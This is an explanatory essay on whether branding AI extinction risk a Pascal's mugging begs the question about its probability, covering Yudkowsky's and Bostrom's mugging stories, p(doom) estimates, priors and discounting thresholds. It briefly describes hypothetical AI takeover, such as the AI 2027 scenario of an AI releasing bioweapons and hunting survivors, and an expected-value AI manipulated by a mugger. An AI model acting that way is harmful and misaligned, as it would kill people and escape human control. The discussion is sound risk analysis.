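# Does calling AI risk a Pascal's mugging assume the tiny probability it asserts?

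## Pascal's mugging and how AI risk came to be called one

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger threatens or promises something so enormous that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to outweigh the small sum he asks for. Weighting each outcome by its probability favors paying him, which seems absurd. Critics of the idea that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity have borrowed the name, arguing that people who worry about extinction let a vast imagined loss outweigh a negligible probability. Those people tend to answer that many of them put the probability at 10 percent or more, so the critics are assuming the very point in dispute.

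### Expected value and the wager

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Hájek and Jackson use the example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $10 plus half of −$1, or $4.50, while declining it is worth nothing. Under standard decision theory, you should choose the option with the highest expected value, so you should take the bet, at least if a dollar is worth the same to you whether you are rich or poor.

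Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to religion in unfinished notes. He argued that belief in God is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. Suppose that God exists with probability p, that anyone who wagers on God then gains an infinite reward, and that every other outcome has some finite value, good or bad. The expected value of wagering on God is p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any p above zero. The expected value of wagering against God is finite. By this argument, even an unbeliever who grants the barest possibility that God exists should wager on God, whether p is a half or one in a trillion.

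The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* discusses several objections to Pascal's argument. One, the many-gods objection, is that the same reasoning supports every religion that offers an infinite reward. As Diderot put it in 1746, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Another is that any action with some chance of leading to the infinite reward has the same infinite expected value as wagering on God. If you toss a coin to decide whether to wager, the expected value is still infinite, because half of infinity is infinity. The same is true of going out for a hamburger, if there is some chance that you end up a believer anyway.

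Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's argument also works with a finite reward, so removing infinity doesn't remove the problem. Pascal's potential audience is finite, so among those who give God's existence any chance at all, there is a lowest probability, and a large enough finite reward makes the argument work even at that probability.

### Five dollars and a very large number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, turned this into a puzzle on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he does not get it.

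The arrows are a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth for numbers too large to write out. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3↑27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high

The known universe does not have enough atoms to write out even the third of these numbers in decimal digits, and the number in the stranger's threat has four arrows.

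The mugger is almost certainly lying, and Yudkowsky does not suggest otherwise. The problem is whether the remaining chance is small enough to offset the number of victims. Yudkowsky was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives each hypothesis a prior (its probability before the evidence comes in) based on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the prior. A story about wizards operating our universe from outside needs a long program, so its prior is tiny. But even a short program can produce an enormous number. Adding a couple of arrows to 3↑↑↑↑3 takes no more than twenty extra bits. This cuts the prior by a factor of about a million at most, but multiplies the number of victims by a factor that ordinary notation cannot express. Yudkowsky's illustration of a tiny probability is a decimal point, then as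 many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction gives a number that is, for all practical purposes, still 3↑↑↑↑3.

The rival possibilities don't cancel out either. With Pascal's infinite rewards, one could argue that one god's heaven offsets another's. But finite quantities offset each other only if they are exactly equal, and any slight mismatch, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, settles the decision. A commenter under the post asked why paying the man should make the killings less likely rather than more. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that is even slightly true of someone with the powers the mugger claims, the calculation favors paying him.

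In Yudkowsky's post, the potential victim is an AI. A person instinctively dismisses the mugger, but a machine built to maximise expected value has no such instinct unless somebody programs one in. Yudkowsky worried that a philosopher might try the trick on an AI as a joke and find that a remote chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives outweighed everything else in its calculations, including the Earth. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars, but he could not say which principle justified refusing. He considered defeating the mugger by penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but called this a hack because it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. He ended without a solution and invited philosophers to find one.

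In the post, Yudkowsky counts the fate of the species among the "mainline" probabilities, the serious concerns that a sane reasoner should not abandon for an "Unseen Magical Prankster," and he never treats human extinction as a mugging.

### Pascal loses his wallet

Two years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the puzzle into the academic literature with *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. It credits Yudkowsky with the name but does not use up-arrow notation. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and offers him a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

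So the mugger changes currency. He claims magical powers from the Seventh Dimension, with which he can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal gives one chance in a quadrillion that the powers are real, and one in 10 quadrillion that the man has them and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Only then does the mugger name his price. (This is the clever part. Pascal's earlier defence was to trust bigger promises less, and he has just given that up by stating one probability for all of them.)

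The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, is worth one day on average, and after subtracting the wallet Pascal breaks even. The mugger then raises the offer to 1,000 quadrillion days:

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal admits he can find no flaw in the mathematics. He mentions his recent doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that no infinite values are involved, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

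Bostrom adds no moral, but he has Pascal state his commitments. Pascal maximises expected value, sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and has no aversion to risk. A reader who thinks Pascal should have kept his wallet has to reject one of those commitments or say what was wrong with his probabilities. Both authors used the story to challenge a rule for making decisions. It gives no test for which real dangers are too improbable to bother with.

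### From puzzle to accusation

People began using the story as an accusation because some arguments about extinction do resemble the mugger's. Hájek and Jackson compare a donation certain to save 1,000 people from malaria with a gift to speculative research on unlikely catastrophes, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion. The gift to research saves 100,000 lives in expectation, yet many people still feel that the malaria donation is better. The stakes argument goes further, holding that even a minute reduction in extinction risk is worth more than any ordinary good because the future could be so large. Bostrom himself published a well-known calculation along those lines in 2013. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers), traces worries about Pascal's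 mugging to "reckless appeals to astronomical stakes" of this sort.

At least one writer, Derek Leben, has embraced the comparison with Pascal, so the label is hardly an insult to his argument. Hájek and Jackson summarise his 2020 Philosophy Now essay, *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, as arguing that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because AI might lead to an infinite loss.

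Mostly, though, the comparison has come from opponents. Yudkowsky's post introducing the thought experiment soon became a standard link in forum arguments about the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded to work on the dangers of AI. A comment of 1 November 2010 cited it in a thread about the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's attack on the institute's "Scary Idea", and Holden Karnofsky's long critique of 11 May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, cited it against the institute.

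Later critics have meant different things by the comparison. The plainest version is a debate speech of 22 May 2024. Stevinson (2024), in *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, says that Pascal's wager gives too little weight to the probability of the event, and that belief in extinction by AI has the same flaw. He openly asserts that the probability is low, calling such catastrophes "very unlikely events that are not backed up with sufficient evidence." He supports this with arguments that do not depend on the comparison with Pascal: the predictions cannot be tested, they rest on long chains of assumptions, and people also panicked about electricity and the telephone.

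In an undated essay, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, tells a version of the story in which an alien needs $20 to repair his ship and promises "$1 bazillion worth of resources" in return. A sophisticated philosopher multiplies the payoff by its probability and pays. Cohen finds this reasoning internally consistent but "kind of… stupid", since a planet of people who reasoned that way would soon be handing all its resources to con artists. He then turns to AI "doomsaying", which he describes as the belief that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon and that any work on AI can only hasten it. He calls both claims "rank speculation".

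Cohen's analogy is an odd fit, because the philosopher in his story pays although he thinks the alien is almost certainly lying, while the doomsayers, as Cohen himself describes them, think catastrophe is certain. If a minute probability is involved, it has to be Cohen's own, and he never quite asserts one. He says that opposite stories, in which AI brings utopia or safety research puts off disaster for centuries, are "just as plausible." That argument is closer to Diderot's imam than to the mugger, and two stories can be equally plausible without either having a one-in-a-quadrillion probability.

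The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow drew a comparison with Pascal after sharing a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Bengio had insisted several times that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to take precautions. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on 16 April, Doctorow (2026) called this "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". He gives no probability, though he admits at the start that he does not believe current techniques will lead to intelligence. His main objection is that the wager has no stopping point. He asks how much more we must spend, after $1.4 trillion, before we conclude that there is no god in the machine. That is a fair question for the people paying for data centres, but a much weaker objection to Bengio, who was asking for safeguards.

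Other critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that nobody can estimate the probability reliably enough to use it. That objection does not require the risk to be small.

### Two probabilities

Even a critic who says outright that "the probability" is tiny has left something open, because there are two probabilities that he could mean.

The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nothing more is done. For AI, people often call it p(doom), and some current estimates are very high. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in *TIME* in October, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) wrote that he believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. The difference-making probability is the probability that a given action averts a catastrophe that would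 otherwise have happened. This second probability is the one to use when calculating whether to give money or change career.

A blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), includes both a baseline risk and a hypothetical reduction in it. Gowers had just agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He remarks that a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "in some circles" not an extreme position, but he does not adopt the figure and describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular view. He also reckons that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a thousandth of the world's population, so he must mean 0.1 percentage points. The baseline figure is 300 times the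 reduction, which is for mathematicians collectively.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that both sides of the dispute have confused the probability of a catastrophe with the probability of preventing it. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that he can do it at one in a bajillion, and he reminds you that the fate of 10 bajillion people depends on the toss. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he says it cannot be, because the probability of hell is 50 percent. Nobody would pay him for that reason, because giving him your wallet has almost no chance of changing the outcome, even though the baseline risk is enormous.

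An action can avert a catastrophe only if the catastrophe was coming, so the difference-making probability can never exceed the baseline risk. If extinction by AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, no donation has a better than one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, and the critic needs no further argument to show that the probability is tiny. But a baseline risk of 50 percent leaves the difference-making probability anywhere between zero and 50 percent. So the usual reply, that p(doom) is high, removes one reason for thinking the sum is Pascalian but not the other, which is that any one person's action may be very unlikely to prevent the catastrophe. Thornley believes that an individual's chance of averting disaster is high enough to avoid the charge, but that claim needs its own evidence.

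In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, Pascal himself gives the tiny probability, one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger argues from it. Most of the people whom critics call victims of a Pascal's mugging over AI have not given such a small probability, and some say 50 percent. The critic must therefore get the tiny probability from somewhere else, and the question is whether the comparison with Pascal helps establish it or only assumes it.

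## The logic of the charge and where the tiny probability enters

Critics usually make the Pascal charge in a sentence or two, without spelling out the argument behind it. In full it might go like this:

1. People who want action against extinction by AI argue that the loss would be so vast that even a small chance of it outweighs other concerns.
2. The chance is in fact tiny. (This is the premise in dispute.)
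3. A vast payoff should not decide what anyone does when its probability is tiny.
4. So nobody should act on the argument about AI.

The mugger story is evidence for premise 3. Most people think Pascal should have kept his wallet, so something must be wrong with letting a vast payoff decide the matter when the odds are as small as his (how small the odds have to be is a separate problem). But the story is not evidence for premise 2, because Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion reflects his doubts about a man in an alley, which have no bearing on what a machine might do.

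An argument begs the question when it uses the disputed point as a premise. An argument can be wrong or badly supported without doing this. Whether it begs the question depends on the opponent. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that we all die at about 50 percent, so he denies premise 2. A critic who tells him that he has fallen for a Pascal's mugging has told him only that they disagree. Someone who wants action but grants that the chance is minute can't complain of circularity, because both sides accept premise 2 and are arguing about premise 3.

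### Four things the charge can mean

Critics who bring up Pascal can mean at least four things by it:

- Tiny risk: AI is so unlikely to cause extinction that we should ignore the possibility.
- Stakes alone: however bad extinction would be, its badness cannot justify action by itself.
- No grounds: nobody has grounds for any probability here, high or low, so only the stakes are left to argue from. Hájek and Jackson treat imprecise and undefined probabilities as different problems for Pascal's wager from extremely low ones.
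- No influence: the risk may be high, but nobody can change it. What has to be tiny is the difference-making probability, as in Thornley's story of God's coin.

To see which of these depend on a tiny baseline risk, suppose the baseline risk is 30 percent. The tiny-risk objection is then false. A critic could still press any of the other three, because none of them includes the claim that extinction is improbable.

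### Arguing from the stakes alone

Some people do argue from the stakes alone, as Derek Leben does in Philosophy Now with a wager that includes an infinite loss. But if a loss is infinite, any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit, which would rule out nearly everything else as well. The blogger Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, jokes about malaria vaccines producing fifty-foot mosquitoes. Nobody can put the chance of that at exactly zero, so if the mosquitoes could kill us all, the same reasoning would rule out the vaccines too.

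There is also a finite version. Brennan describes people who reason that the long-term future could contain septillions of sentient beings, so that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving it matters more than anything else they could do. A septillion is 10^24 and a sextillion is 10^21, so for each septillion beings at stake the sum is:

10^24 × 10^−21 = 1,000 beings helped, on average

Brennan calls this "very silly" on the grounds that, at odds of one in a sextillion, all sorts of other possibilities become just as important. The objection doesn't depend on extinction being improbable. Perhaps the main effect of your life will be to make a stranger late home from work, so that he conceives a different child, who grows up to be the wisest person in history. Nobody knows whether that is more or less likely than one in a sextillion. Brennan also raises a statistical problem called the optimizer's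 curse. If you compare many options and choose the one with the highest estimated value, you will tend to choose one you have overestimated, and the more speculative the estimates, the worse this gets.

We can test whether an argument depends on the stakes alone by shrinking the probability and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Gowers's sum of eight million expected lives counts only people alive today. If mathematicians could cut the risk by only one in a trillion, the sum would be less than a hundredth of one life, and they would have no reason to change fields. But if a septillion future lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one in a trillion still saves a trillion lives in expectation. The stakes-alone objection is therefore a good one against an argument that relies on the septillion future lives, but not against Gowers's.

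The objection isn't circular either. Anyone who says that even a minute reduction in risk would be enough is making an argument that doesn't need a high probability, and the critic is responding to that argument. One commenter under Thornley's post thinks the charge typically arises this way, because people concerned about AI have emphasised the stakes more than they have argued for the risk. The commenter also thinks that a high risk is then a sufficient answer, at least when the question is what society should do. That seems right, provided society can do something about the risk. But this answer replaces the stakes argument with one that depends on the probability, so whoever gives it has to defend an estimate of that probability.

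### When a low probability is fair

The circularity complaint is stronger against the tiny-risk objection, which relies on premise 2. But the critic may have good reasons for that premise, and some claims deserve a very low prior.

The mugger's claim deserves a low probability because it requires physics that nobody has observed and a man in an alley who has mastered it, and because he would make the same speech if he were lying. A long record of similar cases can also justify a low probability, as it does for the chance that a particular flight will crash. With AI, the difficulty is choosing which past cases to count, known as the reference class. Counting earlier technologies suggests a low probability, since none has killed everyone. But one could instead count cases in which a more intelligent species met less intelligent ones, and a commenter under a sceptical post asks why Homo sapiens'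 extermination of the other hominids isn't evidence.

That post, *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, from the newsletter From the New World, tries to argue properly for a very low number. It disputes the common feeling that one should never put the probability of an unprecedented disaster below 1 or 5 percent. The author argues that large systems often push probabilities towards 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins, less than one in a trillion. The post also appeals to economic history, in which scientific and industrial revolutions far bigger than AI has been so far all reached diminishing returns long before anything that would count as superintelligence.

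The chance of 40 heads is one in a trillion if you know that the coins are fair. But if there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has supplied two-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is about 1 percent. The author discusses a similar reply, attributed to the AI researcher Neel Nanda, that the person thinking about a system can still be wrong, however large the system is. The author answers that anyone who wants to overturn a well-supported pattern should bring contrary evidence or find a flaw in the method. But the dispute is about how well coins or past revolutions support a pattern about machines more intelligent than people. And even if probabilities do tend towards 0 or 1, that is no reason to expect 0 rather than 1.

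The historical argument is better because it is about the world and a reader can check it. If AI progress levels off well short of superintelligence, the main extinction scenarios never begin.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, also reaches a low estimate by argument. He makes the best case he can for expecting an AI takeover in one essay and argues against it in the next. He compares AI agents with Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which spent more than a decade making its cars reliable before it opened a fully driverless service to the public. Today's AI agents, by contrast, have impressive abilities but are unreliable. Skorburg thinks this gap protects us from a sudden takeover, though he says it will eventually close. He therefore gives a reason for his low estimate and a condition under which he would have to raise it, while calling AI risk a Pascal's mugging provides neither.

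Reviewers also appeal to low priors without using the term. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the book's thesis "an extraordinary claim" that needs extraordinary evidence. According to the review, the thesis is that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. A claim that both steps are inevitable probably does deserve a low prior, but you can reject it and still think the chance of extinction is 10 or 40 percent.

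A common way to reach a low probability is to list the things that would all have to go wrong. Ten independent steps with a 70 percent chance each have a joint probability of only 2.8 percent. Yudkowsky has objected that people who make such lists seldom list the alternative routes to the same outcome. If there were five independent routes, each with a 2.8 percent chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster would be about 13 percent. The omission matters, though a sceptic could fairly ask Yudkowsky to specify the other four routes.

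### Starting from the conclusion

Many people who dismiss extinction by AI have no argument like these. They find the conclusion preposterous and infer that the reasoning must contain a mistake. This can be a respectable inference. Philosophers call it a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who answered arguments against the existence of an external world by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in those arguments.

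The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all of its premises being true together. Suppose a valid argument for extinction has five premises, and each looks 90 percent likely. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than 5 × 10 = 50 percent, so you should give the conclusion a probability of at least 50 percent. If you are sure that the conclusion deserves no more than 0.1 percent, at least one of the 90 percent estimates was too high, even if you can't say which. If the premises are independent and you lower them all equally, each has to fall to about 25 percent. You would then have to think that every premise is probably false, although each looked likely when you considered it alone.

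The shift is most convincing against the mugging itself. Most readers, like Bostrom's Pascal, can't find the flaw in the mugger's reasoning, but they would still keep their wallets, and they are surely right to. A clever stranger can build an argument faster than his audience can take it apart, so people who acted on every argument they couldn't immediately refute would be easy to rob. By the same reasoning, somebody without the time to study machine learning might say that extinction is so far outside ordinary experience that the argument for it probably contains a hidden error.

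The psychologist Steven Pinker begins in this spirit in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he puts the heading "Really? Really?" over a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the passage, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and then uses drones to kill the survivors. Pinker notes that one of the forecast's authors, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker adds that this estimate makes extinction by AI likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

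Alexander's figure covers every way in which AI might kill everyone, and the story with the drones is only one of them. That story can be very improbable while the total is not, just as a man is sure to die someday even though he is very unlikely to die on a Tuesday in Lisbon. The comparison does make the estimate feel strange, but ridiculing the most detailed version doesn't show that the total is small.

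A deeper problem is that Moore could see his hands, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will not cause extinction. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence, because people in a world about to be destroyed would also have survived until then. The feeling that a conclusion is absurd may also have little to do with the arguments. Gowers writes that he had resisted thinking about extinction by AI, partly because he feared that it would confront him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. In a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us. He now counts his objections from that period among those that occur to everybody first and already have well-known answers. Gowers is a Fields medallist, and his incredulity was still weaker evidence than he had thought, though this does not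 prove that the sceptics are wrong.

People could also misuse the shift by applying it to every conclusion they dislike. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog makes this complaint in the title of *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, and thinks the wager itself does less harm than the lessons people draw from it.

The Moorean shift is circular in an argument between two people who disagree, since it starts by denying what the other person is trying to establish. It need not be circular for one person deciding what to believe, because everybody has to weigh a new argument against what they already think. It can therefore make a sceptic's view reasonable without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it.

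### One body of evidence, two priors

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes the disagreement easier to locate. To apply its simplest form, you multiply the odds you gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of that evidence if it is false.

Imagine two people who see the same evidence about AI. They agree that it is 1,000 times as likely to turn up in a world where AI will cause extinction as in a world where it will not. That is very strong evidence, much stronger than people on either side could expect the other to concede in practice. The two differ only in their priors:

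| | Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 : 999,999 | 1,000 : 999,999 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Worrier | 1 in 100 | 1 : 99 | 1,000 : 99 | about 91 percent |

Neither the sceptic nor the worrier has made an arithmetic mistake, ignored evidence, or let the size of the loss affect the probability. They end up so far apart because their priors were far apart. Calling the worrier a victim of Pascal's mugging changes nothing in the table, because the charge is not evidence about AI and gives no reason to prefer one in a million to one in a hundred. An argument about the prior would help, such as the ones from economic history or from the fate of the other hominids.

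Even the sceptic in this example now assigns a probability of one in 1,000, which is too high to count as Pascalian. Bostrom's Pascal gave the same probability to the mugger's first offer, before the mugger claimed magical powers. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the sceptic's probability to 50 percent, so evidence can, at least in principle, overcome a prior of one in a million.

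A prior of 10^−20, however, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10^17 to reach one in 1,000, and no warning that people could realistically get in advance would be that strong. Yudkowsky tests rules for reasoning about disasters by asking what would happen if the planet really were in danger, and he rejects any rule that would guarantee inaction. This test seems too strict if it forbids all very low priors, since the mugger could then demand that his own claim not be given one. But it is a sensible warning against choosing a prior that only the catastrophe itself could refute.

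### Fermi's ten percent

People can also agree that a danger is remote and mean very different probabilities. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi to take seriously the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and with it an atomic bomb. According to Szilard's account, reprinted in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, their colleague Isidor Rabi told him that Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When the two of them asked Fermi why, he said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could perhaps follow. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

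When Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", a listener could have taken him to mean one in a million, until Rabi asked what he meant and Fermi said ten percent. It is also worth asking critics who say that extinction by AI is very unlikely what probability they mean. If they mean ten percent, or even one percent, the case for worrying about AI is not a Pascal's mugging, though there may be other reasons to oppose what the worriers propose.

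Yudkowsky draws a more cynical lesson, that the sceptic picks whatever number will end the conversation. He thinks Fermi had no physical reason for a figure as low as ten percent, since the physics of the time should have led one to expect chain reactions. He suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said one percent, and that if he had expected Rabi to object to that too, he would have said one in ten thousand, or "too small to consider".

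This is conjecture about Fermi. Yudkowsky admits that he may be unkind to Fermi, who was famously good at estimating and could have made an honest calculation on the spot. The doubt also had a basis in physics. Fermi's young collaborator Herbert Anderson later wrote that nothing known at the time guaranteed that fission would release neutrons, and that somebody had to observe and measure them first. Chain reactions turned out to be possible, but that does not show that ten percent was a bad estimate, since things with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten.

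The suspicion that sceptics choose a convenient probability is more plausible when applied to sceptics in general, because someone can say "Pascal" without committing to a figure. But people who argue that AI is dangerous can choose convenient numbers too. Ten percent is high enough to be alarming and low enough to sound moderate. Yudkowsky once reviewed a talk that made the case for his own institute, in which the speaker gave an 80 percent chance that AI would ever arrive and an 80 percent chance that AI without safeguards would kill us. He found both figures suspicious, the sort people arrive at when they are unconsciously trying to sound reasonable.

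### What the sceptic can say back

A sceptic has two good replies to the accusation of circularity. The first is that "Pascal's mugging" may be shorthand. People who have read the arguments that AI could cause human extinction and found them hopeless don't want to go through them again every time the subject comes up. Doctorow is fairly open about using the phrase this way. Before he mentions Pascal, he calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction", and his low opinion of the risk does not depend on the comparison. Used this way, the charge is not circular, because the support for premise 2 comes from outside the comparison.

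But then the critic is reporting a conclusion, which may deserve some weight as testimony if the critic knows the subject, as a doctor's "it's nothing" does. A listener can't tell from the label alone whether the critic has examined the question. Critics who mean it as shorthand should be able to give the full argument, as Skorburg can.

The other reply is that people accused of falling for a mugging also assume a probability when they say "It isn't Pascalian, because the risk is 10 percent". That probability is certainly in dispute. The economist Tim Harford quotes a tweet by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, introduces such figures by asking why one shouldn't "just make up a number".

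How much this symmetry matters depends on what the critic has claimed. Critics often claim that other people let a vast loss outweigh a probability they themselves know to be tiny. Whether that is true depends on what those people believe, not on whether they are right. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety for the chance of extinction in the next decade. They gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. None of them gave a minute figure and then appealed to the size of the future. If their numbers are much too high, they have misjudged the probability, like a man who misreads a flood map and buys flood insurance for a house on a hill. The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't address that mistake.

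If the claim is instead that the risk really is too small to act on, the beliefs of people who worry about AI can't settle it. Brennan's respondents are not a neutral sample. As Brennan acknowledges, people who conclude that AI will soon kill everyone tend to take jobs trying to prevent it, while those who conclude otherwise do something else, and people whose colleagues put the risk at 99 percent can come to think of 50 percent as moderate. Brennan doesn't accept even 10 percent and, when pressed for a figure, offers "maybe 1%".

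The two sides don't need equally precise numbers, however. A critic who dismisses the danger as Pascalian has to show that the probability is tiny, while someone who only wants to resist that dismissal can be unsure whether it is 1 percent or 20 percent. Even if an estimate of 10 percent were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be one in a thousand.

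## How small a probability must be before it can be ignored

One in a thousand is a small chance, but calling AI risk a Pascal's mugging requires a probability so low that you may ignore the outcome however bad it would be. Several people have proposed thresholds for this, all below 10 percent, and the highest is about 60 trillion times the lowest.

### Where people have drawn the line

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a problem about a coin game. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected value of the game to Paul is:

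1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected winnings are infinite, yet few people would pay a fortune to play. According to a history quoted in the LessWrong post *People neglect small probability events*, Bernoulli suggested that people treat more than five tosses as "morally impossible" and ignore the prizes beyond that point. One game in 32 lasts more than five tosses, and leaving those games out cuts the expected winnings to about two and a half ducats.

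Philosophers call ignoring very small probabilities "probability discounting", or "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli. In its simplest form, you pick a threshold and treat any outcome less likely than that as if it could not happen. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet used similar reasoning to arrive at 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

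Any of these rules would have let Bostrom's Pascal ignore his one-in-10-quadrillion chance and keep his wallet. They would also let us ignore the one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the far future that Brennan called very silly. But a 10 percent risk of extinction is a thousand times Buffon's threshold and 200 trillion times Monton's.

### Splitting the risk

Buffon's number is the chance of dying in a single day. If the man's daily risk stays the same, he has about a 3.6 percent chance of dying within the year, and reasonable people do make wills. So whether he can ignore the chance of dying depends on how long a period he considers.

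The risk from AI can be divided in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 365,000 per day, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Getting below Monton's would take slices of about 16 microseconds. If you can ignore each slice, it seems you can ignore the whole century's risk. Kosonen makes the point with a pandemic that strikes between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055, and says it would be mad to ignore a high total risk on such grounds.

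The obvious remedy is to count every extinction as the same outcome, but someone who ignores small probabilities needs a general rule for which outcomes count as the same. One possible rule groups outcomes by how good they are. But if humanity dies at two o'clock rather than at one, people live an hour longer, so the two extinctions differ slightly in value and again count as separate outcomes.

Another version, tail discounting, ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores only those at the far ends, where the combined probability is tiny. The hourly extinctions are next to each other in this ranking, so their probabilities add up. Kosonen thinks this version probably would not require ignoring extinction even if its probability were tiny, provided that still worse outcomes were likely enough. However, a trader could get someone who follows the rule to pay for something they could have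 kept for free.

It is doubtful that any repair succeeds. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that a rule for ignoring improbable possibilities always depends on how you divide them up. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) reject thresholds for negligible risk. They argue that such a rule either recommends ignoring things like a person's certain death or is too demanding for anyone with ordinary limits to apply. (A certain death can be divided into many possible ways of dying, each improbable.) *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) similarly argues that any procedure for separating harmless small probabilities from troublesome ones either brings the extreme gambles back or makes preferences cyclical.

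You can split precautions as well as risks. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many separate defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are a million missiles, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The chance of at least one hit is over 99.99 percent if every operator fires, but none of them will fire if each applies Buffon's threshold to their own missile.

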